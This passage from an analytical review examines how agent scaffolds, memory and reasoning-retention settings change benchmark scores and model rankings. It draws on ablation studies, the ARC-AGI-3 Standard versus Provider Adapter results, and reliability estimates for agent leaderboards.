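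Tool use accounts for most of the additive model's 91.6% fit. The 16 scaffolds with tools average 0.204 and the 16 without average 0.043. Whether an agent has tools explains about 86% of the variance by itself. The separate effects of the other four components explain another 5.5%, which leaves 8.4% for interactions and noise. Among agents with the same access to tools, the additive model therefore explains only about 40% of the variance, so its high overall fit is weak evidence that planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection act independently.

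Liu also fitted a model with an interaction for each pair of parts, and it was worse at predicting scores left out of the fit. This model estimates 16 numbers from 32 scores, so its worse predictions show that there were too few data to measure the interactions, not that there are none. The 16 scores with tools have a standard deviation of 0.040, while the score of a single unchanged scaffold varies from seed to seed by 0.027 to 0.049, so 16 runs of one scaffold would have varied about as much. One run of 100 questions per agent is too little to distinguish these 16 agents reliably.

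### Tools, wording and order

The measured effect of tool use is partly an artefact, because the tool-use paragraph contains the command for submitting an answer. Liu acknowledges that agents without this paragraph have no such command, which partly explains their low scores. The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the scores of the full scaffold and the empty one. On GSM8K they add up to 0.24, which is also the full scaffold's score, so the agent with none of the five parts must have solved no problems, even though a model with 8 billion parameters can solve some school maths problems. Even the best scaffold's 43% is low, since the older Llama2-13B did slightly better on other GSM8K problems when Battle and Gollapudi simply asked it to reason in steps. The scores may depend as much on whether the model can handle the scaffold's commands and limits as on how well it reasons.

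The limit of 256 tokens per step could also disadvantage larger scaffolds, because a model that has to write a plan, notes, evidence and a reflection may run out of tokens before it gives a command. In Zhang and Zhang's tests, a similar limit on reply length explained most of the apparent benefit of brief reasoning for Phi-4.

To rule out the possibility that longer instructions do harm simply by being longer, Liu replaced the components with meaningless padding of the same length. Agents with two real components scored 0.198, and those with padding scored 0.031. But agents without tools also score about 0.031, so the padding seems to have replaced tool use as well. A better control would keep the tools and add padding.

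Liu then rewrote the paragraphs in three equivalent versions and tested six scaffolds with each. Tool use alone beat the full scaffold in all three versions, by 3%, 20% and 13%. But the order of the six scaffolds varied greatly, with rank correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49 between versions. Six scaffolds in random order would often produce correlations of that size, so there is little reason to expect the second-best scaffold with one wording to come second with another.

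The order of the paragraphs also affected scores in a preliminary test. For the agent with planning and tool use, the best order scored 62% higher than the worst. The paper's main result is a 32% gap between tool use alone and the full scaffold, so rearranging two paragraphs may change the score more than adding four.

### Agents for data science and biology

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested larger parts with many more runs. Its agents entered competitions on Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The researchers tried 16 configurations of one agent, all using the model DeepSeek-V3.2, on 75 past and 25 current competitions, and completed over 4,000 runs.

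As in Liu's results, one component, here the ability to test and revise, mattered far more than the rest. An agent that wrote its program once and submitted the result scored 18.7 on the past competitions. When it could run the program, look at the outcome and revise up to ten times, it scored 52.4. According to the study's published summary, most of this gain came from repairing faulty first drafts. Removing access to documentation and similar solutions lowered the score by 11.2 points on the past competitions, for which such solutions are public.

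Eight of the configurations cover every combination of including or omitting three further parts: a log of earlier experiments, a written plan, and a division of work among several agents. Here are their scores on the past competitions.

| | Neither log nor plan | Log | Plan | Log and plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.4 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 53.2 |
| Several agents | 44.1 | 45.2 | 44.8 | 43.1 |

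Dividing the work lowers the score by 8.3 to 10.1 points in every column, so this effect hardly depends on the other two parts. The log and the plan make no clear difference. The paper reports a harmful interaction because the agent with all three parts scores about three points less than the separate effects predict. However, another configuration, "all components", is described as having the same parts but scores 38.7 instead of 43.1. Either the two differ in some unreported way, or identical agents can score 4.4 points apart, in which case a three-point gap is weak evidence of an interaction.

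The large loss from dividing the work may still be specific to this model or this way of dividing it. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Heydari, Yan and colleagues compared 260 configurations using three model families to find out when several agents do better than one.

Small tests make it even harder to tell which combination is best. *Evaluating System Design Choices in Biomedical AI Agents* varied two parts of Biomni, an agent for biomedical research: a retriever, which selects tools for the agent, and a critic, which reviews its work. Two models were each tested in six settings on 50 questions. The best score was 60%, from GPT-4.1 with the retriever and a critic at the end of the run. The study presents its evidence as preliminary, which is appropriate because a score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. With an error that large,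 the highest of twelve equally good systems would beat their average by about 11 points through luck.

### Memories that store something

Liu's memory was only an instruction, so it could not give the model information that wasn't already in its context. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested memories that store and retrieve information, together with several methods of reasoning. In one of its environments, the agent works as a courier in a simulated city and is scored on its hourly profit.

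With GPT-5 mini and the reasoning method of Yao and colleagues, the agent earned 8.54 with a basic memory that returned raw observations and 30.67 with MemoryBank, which also keeps summaries of past experience and general lessons. For an agent that planned first, the same change in memory raised earnings from 6.18 to 26.78. With plain step-by-step reasoning, better memories brought smaller and less consistent gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that a memory has to suit the reasoning method that uses it.

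They also found that reflection helped weak combinations of reasoning and memory a lot and strong ones only a little. This looks like diminishing returns, which makes sense because an agent that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to correct.

The effect of a memory component can also depend on how developers trained the model. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the courier task both with and without summaries of its history. They then replaced the basic memory with MemoryBank in both trained versions and in the untrained model. Profit rose from 0.00 to 2.90 in the untrained model and from 5.83 to 7.07 in the model trained with summaries, but fell from 5.62 to 4.03 in the model trained without them. They suggest that the model trained without summaries had learned to rely on the format of its training prompts and couldn't make good use of the new text. These changes are much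 smaller than the gains with GPT-5 mini, but they are a reason to repeat an ablation after retraining a model.

Two memories can also give conflicting guidance. In a database test in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026), one memory stored facts from earlier attempts and another stored advice based on the agent's mistakes. The facts already named the table the agent needed, but the advice began with an instruction to list all tables. The agent followed the advice in four of five attempts and wasted a step each time. Adding the facts to the advice also lowered the share of tasks solved within five attempts from 58.8% to 52.9%. These percentages correspond to 10 and 9 out of 17, so the drop may be a single task, and the wasted steps are better evidence of a conflict.

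### An experiment with almost no noise

Because runs vary so much, none of these studies can measure precisely how much the parts interact. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) avoided the problem by using a tiny task and reading the answer directly from the model's probabilities. Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B completed "3+2=". Before the sum, the prompt could contain at most one of seven short texts, such as "Pretend you're a math expert", and any subset of ten solved examples, five of which were wrong. That makes 8 × 2^10 = 8,192 prompts. A prompt's score is the probability of "5" as the next token, divided by its probability when the prompt is only "3+2=".

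An additive model explained 72% of the variance for Mistral and 77% for GPT-OSS. The scores involve no random sampling, so the remaining variance can't be due to chance, and the effects of the parts must depend on one another to some extent. These percentages come from a model without interactions, but Liu cites them as the fit of a model with pairwise interactions. Liu then infers from the better fit in *More Is Not Always Better* that scaffold parts interact more systematically than pieces of a prompt, although a better additive fit would suggest less interaction. When Lauziere and colleagues added interactions among the examples, the fit rose to between 78% and 86%, depending on the model and the method.

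Many of the interactions involved wrong examples. One wrong example made the right answer less likely, but adding a second usually did less harm than that example would have done alone. The short texts had erratic effects. An expert persona raised Mistral's score very slightly and cut GPT-OSS's to almost zero, while the false rule "To do addition, subtract the two numbers" slightly helped both. The drop in GPT-OSS's score may partly reflect the scoring, which is based only on the next token and so gives no credit for a right answer later in a sentence.

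This experiment also shows that an additive model can be far off for a particular prompt. The bare sum scores exactly 1 by definition, but the additive model predicts 1.6 for Mistral and 3.3 for GPT-OSS. The estimated effects of the parts correlate almost perfectly with their Shapley values (0.97 and 0.997), so calculating both would not reveal the error. A developer who used these averages to decide what to add to the bare prompt would, for GPT-OSS, start from a score more than three times the true one.

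## One model, two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

A scaffold can interact with a model's settings as well as with its other parts. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of reasoning, found a large interaction of this kind in September 2026. As it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it ran one model on the same 55 puzzle games with two scaffolds, at six levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies). More effort raised the score a lot with one scaffold and hardly at all with the other. The scaffolds differ in how much of its earlier thinking the model can still read.

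### The games and the score

An ARC-AGI-3 game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Later levels build on what the agent learned in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games and 55 "Semi-Private" ones, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed.

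The score rewards finishing a level in few actions. If people typically need h actions for a level (roughly the median among those who finish it) and the agent needs a, the level scores

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

and an unfinished level scores zero. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but its text limits a level to 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on another scaffold for these games, restates the official scorer with the cap applied after squaring.) The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

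In a game with five levels, an agent that finishes only the first three, using as many actions as a person, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it needs twice as many actions, it scores 25% on each of those levels and 10% on the game. ARC Prize stops the agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so an agent that finishes a level just before the cutoff scores 4% on it. A low score can therefore mean that the agent failed to solve the games or that it solved them slowly.

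### What the model can still read

Suppose the agent clicks a red block and a wall on the other side of the grid moves. The model concludes in its private reasoning that red blocks control walls, and it replies with its next click. The scaffold determines whether the model still has that conclusion one move later.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July, ARC Prize's scaffold deleted all of the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and any brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes at least one character, the context holds at most 42 grids. People need about 50 actions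 for one of the longer levels in the public games, so the model could lose the start of a level before reaching its end.

OpenAI changed both settings. With *retained reasoning*, the model's private reasoning stays in the context, so its conclusion about red blocks is still available at the next move. With *compaction*, when a conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the older part, much as in Claude Code. If the summary includes the rule about red blocks, the model can still use it after the grids that revealed it are gone.

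ARC Prize now calls its own scaffold the Standard harness and the alternative the Provider Adapter harness. Its September description of the Standard harness sounds more generous than OpenAI's, since according to ARC Prize a model can carry forward notes of its choice throughout a game. Both descriptions could fit the same software. The system prompt in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* already told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, and a model can keep a note indefinitely by copying it into each new reply. But "throughout" could also mean that ARC Prize had begun to protect notes from truncation, so Standard scores from July and September may not be comparable.

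In April, ARC Prize intended to use no harness for official scores, by which it meant only this minimal interface. Since September, however, it has reported results from both scaffolds.

### Two settings and two missing scores

OpenAI tested its settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, using the 25 public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. With 25 games, each is worth 4 points, so the gain equals about six games going from nothing to full marks. OpenAI gives only two of the four scores that a factorial design would produce:

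| | Oldest messages dropped | Compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning deleted | 13.3% | not given |
| Reasoning retained | not given | 38.3% |

The 25 points could come almost entirely from retained reasoning, almost entirely from compaction, or from the two together when neither would do much alone. The two settings quite likely interact. Retained reasoning takes up space, so without compaction it could push old observations out of the context sooner. Compaction without retained reasoning has only moves, grids and brief notes to summarise. OpenAI reports that the model thought less before each action once it could read its earlier thoughts. This explains part of the saving in tokens, but doesn't show how much of the score came from retained reasoning.

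OpenAI also measured the conversation limit in tokens instead of characters. It considers this difference minor because most of the text is grids, in which each character is one token. But reasoning is prose, and a token of prose usually covers several characters, so the new limit leaves somewhat more room for the reasoning that OpenAI had decided to keep.

The revision gives the model conclusions it would otherwise have to work out again, and sometimes the only remaining record of an observation lost to truncation. This changes the information the model has, not just how it is presented, so a lower score without the revision is not evidence of fragility.

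### Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 Semi-Private games and published these scores and costs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
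| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |

The Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than the Standard scaffold at every level of reasoning effort. Its lowest score, with effort set to "none", is 34 points above the Standard scaffold's highest. Raising effort from "none" to "max" adds 27.5 points with the Standard scaffold and 1.9 with the Provider Adapter.

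ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run rather than average several, so small differences in the table mean little. Each game is worth 1.8 points, and all six Provider Adapter scores are within two games of one another. Their average is 98.3%, and the much-quoted 99.9% is the highest of the six.

ARC Prize reports that the Provider Adapter was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both scaffolds. This comparison covers only about a third of the 480 possible combinations (80 games, counting the public ones, at six effort levels), and they are the ones where the Standard scaffold worked best.

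Strangely, "low" effort scored 17.7 points below "none" in the Standard column. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference would have a standard error of about 8 points even if every game's result varied between runs as much as these averages allow. With private reasoning turned off, the model has to think in its visible reply, which the Standard scaffold carries forward. At "low", it may move that thinking into its private reasoning, which the scaffold deletes. The Provider Adapter keeps the thinking in either case, and its scores show no such dip. This explanation is a guess, but anyone with the replays could test it by comparing the length of the model's visible notes at the two levels.

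### An interaction that depends on the scale

The interaction between effort and scaffold is 1.9 − 27.5 = −25.6 percentage points. With the Provider Adapter, a score of 96.7% left room for a gain of only 3.3 points, so the interaction may not mean that reasoning effort matters much less with good memory than with poor memory.

Statisticians often deal with such ceilings by using log odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 100%. The gains from "none" to "max" are then

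log(0.627/0.373) − log(0.352/0.648) = 0.519 + 0.610 ≈ 1.13

with the Standard scaffold and

log(0.986/0.014) − log(0.967/0.033) = 4.255 − 3.378 ≈ 0.88

with the Provider Adapter. In points, the second gain is 7% of the first, but in log odds it is 78%, and most of the interaction has disappeared.

The interaction reverses on a third scale, the percentage reduction in the missing score. Maximum effort reduces the missing score by 42% with the Standard scaffold (from 64.8 to 37.3 points) and by 58% with the Provider Adapter (from 3.3 to 1.4 points). Anyone who cares mainly about the remaining failures could therefore conclude that effort helps more when the model has a good memory.

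This calculation is only an illustration, because the score is an average of squared and capped efficiencies, not a pass rate, and can't be read as the odds of any event. The result is also unstable near the ceiling, where 1.9 points is about what one game contributes to the score. If "high" replaces "max" in the comparison, the gain in log odds is 0.80 with the Standard scaffold and 3.53 with the Provider Adapter, and the interaction changes sign on this scale too. The percentage points in the table are no more natural a scale, because they depend on ARC Prize's choice to square the ratio of human actions to agent actions. An agent that finishes every level with twice as many actions as a human gets 25%, but would get 50% without the squaring.

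Some interactions survive any change of scale. Let f be the score and g any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. If adding a part raises f in one configuration and lowers it in another, it does the same to g(f), because g preserves the order of the scores. A sign flip therefore can't be an artefact of the scale. The reverse also holds for a table of four scores. If each of the two changes raises the score whether or not the other is present, the lowest score a and the highest score d lie on either side of the middle two, b and c. One can then always stretch the scale until

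g(a) + g(d) = g(b) + g(c),

which means that the effects are additive. The four scores for "none" and "max" are of this kind.

No rescaling can make the effects of structured reasoning and reflection additive in Liu's results for the smaller Llama model. In the single run, structured reasoning lowered the tool-using agent's score without reflection and raised it with reflection, although chance may have produced these effects. Astra's table may also contain a sign flip. Going from "none" to "low" lowers the score by 17.7 points with the Standard scaffold and raises it by 1.3 with the Provider Adapter. The loss is probably real, but the gain is less than one game's worth.

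### A common interface or the deployed product

ARC Prize wants its official scores to show how well a model handles a task nobody has prepared it for. For its early tests, it hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three of the public games, then tried the scaffolds on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such scores partly measure the human intelligence that went into the scaffold. Giving every model the same minimal interface avoids this problem and allows providers to be compared.

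OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model in isolation. It trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A scaffold that deletes the reasoning therefore tests them under conditions few customers would encounter. OpenAI's two settings contain no information about the games, and any developer can turn them on.

François Chollet, the head of the benchmark's design, largely accepted this distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out scaffolds made for the benchmark while allowing general settings available to all users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but found it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

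A common interface does not affect all models equally. Deleting private reasoning hurts a model that has learned to plan in private much more than one that writes its plans into its replies. The comparison with people also partly supports OpenAI's approach. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and AI systems the same procedure. Its human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

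A weakness of testing a model as deployed is that the provider chooses the conditions and can change them. In July, OpenAI recommended compaction as the setting that matched its products. Its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that each compaction can leave out details, and introduces a replacement in Codex that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of the conversation. OpenAI planned to make this the default for Astra within weeks. A score for the deployed system therefore goes out of date when the scaffold changes, even if the model stays the same.

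It is also becoming harder to separate a model from its scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from scaffolds will move behind the providers' interfaces, as step-by-step prompting did when developers trained models to reason. OpenAI has already done this with retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is sensible because a buyer who will use OpenAI's own service needs a different number from a researcher comparing models from several companies.

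### Which conclusions changed

OpenAI's experiment undermined the conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not learn much from playing. ARC Prize had earlier studied the logs of two other models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out why they failed. ARC Prize counts carrying lessons from one level to the next among the abilities that the games test, and a model looks bad at this if the scaffold deletes its lessons. Sol's score of 38.3% is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester on the public games.

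The comparison between Sol and Claude Opus 5 became less certain. In July, Opus 5 led by 30.2% to 7.8% on the Semi-Private games, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited this to stronger logical reasoning. Some of the lead may instead have come from the deletion of Sol's reasoning. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. But Sol's 38.3% doesn't show that it is ahead either, because that score comes from the public games. Sol did better on those even with the official scaffold (13.3%, against 7.8% on the Semi-Private games), and ARC Prize has described them as easier than the Semi-Private games in its paper and as harder in its testing policy.

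The conclusion that Astra is much better than Sol is well supported. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and mentioned Astra's different scaffold only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had repeated the comparison without that caveat, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. Even if ARC Prize adjusted the Standard scaffold over the summer, a 55-point lead leaves little doubt that Astra is the stronger model.

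The claim that Astra plays as efficiently as people depends on the scaffold. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, which is too low for a comparable result across all the games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and it believes that a system with such intelligence should also be able to solve the games with the Standard scaffold.

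The gap between the scaffolds has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results from December, says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the Standard scaffold, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. If these figures are right, the two models differ by 2.5 points with the adapters and by 20.5 with the Standard scaffold. These figures also leave almost no room for the adapter scores to rise, so further progress on these games can show up only in the Standard scores or in the number of actions.

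## Whether the scaffold changes which model looks best

When two leading models from OpenAI and Google played ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold changed the size of the lead but not which model was ahead. Someone choosing between models mainly needs to know which is ahead, so it matters whether a scaffold helps some models more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 recorded attempts on 22 agent benchmarks and split the variation in results into parts due to the model, the task, the scaffold and their interactions.

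### What a shared scaffold cancels

The score of model m with scaffold s, averaged over many tasks, can be written as

y_ms = μ + M_m + S_s + I_ms,

where μ is the overall average, M_m is the model's own effect, S_s is the scaffold's effect on all models, and I_ms is the extra amount that this model gains or loses with this scaffold. If two models use the same scaffold, the difference between them is

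y_1s − y_2s = (M_1 − M_2) + (I_1s − I_2s).

S_s has dropped out, so a scaffold can't reorder models that it affects equally. The interaction remains, and it reverses the order if it favours the weaker model by more than M_1 − M_2. S_s cancels only if both models use the same scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), for example, ran most Claude models in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, so its main results describe combinations of model and scaffold, as the paper points out.

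Hardy and colleagues define *reliability* as the share of the variance in the measured scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. With n tasks and k scaffolds it is

R = V_model / (V_model + V_task×model/n + V_interaction/k + V_rest/(nk)).

V_interaction is the variance of I_ms, V_task×model reflects models that are unusually good or bad at particular tasks, and V_rest includes chance. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by n disappear, which leaves a ceiling of

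V_model / (V_model + V_interaction/k).

Suppose that V_model is 3, V_interaction is 6, V_task×model is 10 and V_rest is 30. These invented variances give the following reliabilities.

| | One scaffold | Two scaffolds | Five scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited tasks | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

With 500 runs per model, a tester would get a reliability of 0.33 from 500 tasks with one scaffold, but 0.69 from 100 tasks, each run with five scaffolds.

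The same results can rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold very reliably. If the question is which combination works best, the effects of the scaffold and the interaction are part of what the test should measure, and only the tasks and chance add noise. With a scaffold variance of 2 and a task-by-scaffold variance of 10, the reliability on 100 tasks is

(3 + 2 + 6) / (3 + 2 + 6 + (10 + 10 + 30)/100) = 11/11.5 ≈ 0.96.

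### How reliable the rankings are

Hardy and colleagues' main results cover nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton run to compare agents publicly. The data include 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The table gives the median reliability estimates.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fixed combinations | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
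|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

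If the scores follow a normal distribution, a test with a reliability of 0.148 puts a random pair of models in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reliability of 0.841 raises this to 87%. Adding tasks would hardly improve reliability. The largest possible gain is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer requests under an airline's rules. The two benchmarks with the most tasks have low reliability for models, while CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent reproduces results from published papers using the original code, has the highest with only 45 tasks.

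Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. This measure equals the reliability ceiling for one scaffold, which is the reliability a test would have with unlimited tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, the agreement estimate (0.151) nearly matches the published ceiling (0.153), so the published reliabilities appear to be for tests with a single scaffold, although Hardy and colleagues say they reflect the number of scaffolds in the data. If they are for a single scaffold, averaging over the two scaffolds already in the data would raise the Online-Mind2Web ceiling to about 0.27. The figures also imply that the interaction variance is about five and a half times the model variance on Online-Mind2Web,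 but only an eighth of it on CORE-Bench Hard.

These estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The data for USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, cover 13 models but only 14 pairings of model and scaffold, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. SciCode's reliability is high in log odds, the scale Hardy and colleagues used, but lower with ordinary scores. Every model solved fewer than 10% of SciCode's tasks, and log odds magnify small differences between low scores.

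A good benchmark can produce a low figure. If the models are about equally capable, V_model is small and even a modest interaction can reorder them. The same benchmark might have ranked an earlier group of models well if they differed more in capability.

For comparisons of general ability, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks. In their projections, going from one benchmark to nine raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Their combined estimate of each model's ability also had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of scores. However, each of the four comparisons involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the differences is statistically clear.

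### Large gaps, with and without a new ranking

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. They cite score gaps between scaffolds from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software-repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold built for such work, and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% with SWE-agent and 12% with the general-purpose scaffold, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

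For this benchmark, the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed contain 24 models, two scaffolds and 26 combinations. Only two models therefore ran with both scaffolds, so at least one of these three gaps must come from other results. Even if all the figures are right, a gap of 34 points need not change a ranking. Switching to the weaker scaffold lowers the scores of Sonnet and GPT-5 by the same number of points, so Sonnet leads by 22 points with either one, although the switch halves Sonnet's score and cuts GPT-5's by three quarters. o4-mini has a wider gap, so it loses ground to the other two with the weaker scaffold.

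In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison and registered his predictions in advance. GAIA questions require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace gave five models 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was the ReAct loop of Yao and colleagues, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

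| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At least one model has a gap of 10 points or more between scaffolds on Level 1 | Confirmed: Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 23 points |
| The most capable models have smaller gaps | Rejected: on Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 had one of the largest gaps |
| The planner, actor and rater beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1 | Largely true of the Claude models, but not of Gemini or GPT-5.5 |
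| Planning first helps most on questions with attached files | Rejected: one of ten comparisons supported it and four contradicted it |

The largest gap was on Level 2, where Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. But these scores leave out attempts that failed because the software couldn't read an error code from Anthropic's web tool. Counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. Leaving them out could exaggerate the gap if the fault mostly occurred on difficult questions.

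Another problem with the comparison is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two had identical tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount over ReAct (1.20 and 1.29 in log odds), so the tools may explain much of the apparent benefit of planning.

The results also contain a change in the ranking, between two models that the fault did not affect. Starace's published scores and differences imply these approximate percentages on Level 2:

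| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |

GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by about 7 points with ReAct but trails it by about 4 with the third scaffold, which plans first. Gemini gains 17 points from the change and GPT-5.5 only 6. With 86 questions, chance could easily produce a lead of 4 points, so it isn't clear that Gemini is better with the third scaffold. Still, a tester would probably pick GPT-5.5 after using only ReAct and Gemini after using only the third scaffold.

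### Where the scaffold hardly mattered

Dan and colleagues tested three openly available models with three scaffolds on all 642 of their software-repair tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, also provide tools for reading, searching and editing files, and they don't have that limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

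| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The scaffold accounts for 0.29% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, and the interaction for 0.36%. These numbers sound negligible, but the choice of model accounts for only 2.65%. The task accounts for about 32%, and the rest is variation between individual attempts. What matters for a ranking is the interaction relative to the model. Putting both into the formula gives a ceiling of 2.65/(2.65 + 0.36) ≈ 0.88 for one scaffold, close to the figure for CORE-Bench Hard. (The two calculations use different scales, so the comparison is rough.)

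Most of that reliability comes from Inkling ranking last with every scaffold. Kimi leads GLM with two scaffolds and trails it with Pi by about four tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Changing the scaffold therefore doesn't change which model is clearly weakest, but it does change which of the two nearly equal models scores higher.

Scaffolds also differ in token use. Kimi used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, while GLM used 3.5 to 3.7 million with every scaffold. A buyer might reasonably choose Pi for Kimi to reduce cost, even though Kimi solves slightly fewer tasks with it.

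In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 command-line tasks with three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%, so Qwen was ahead with all three. The scaffolds differed much more in token use, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

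Both findings are less certain than they look. The interval for MiniMax's 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, and the breakdown of failures that Vats and Golev published implies slightly fewer solved tasks, which would widen the gap to 10. The token totals come from the scaffolds' own records. Goose's records average roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which is suspiciously low if each turn sends the model its instructions and the history so far, so Goose may not count all the text it sends.

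Starace cites a broader study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, which found that changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the models' ranking stable. This is to be expected if most of the scaffold's effect is shared by all models, as with Sonnet and GPT-5 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

### What could explain the different results

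Some of these scores are close to 100%, so the next table also gives the gaps in log odds.

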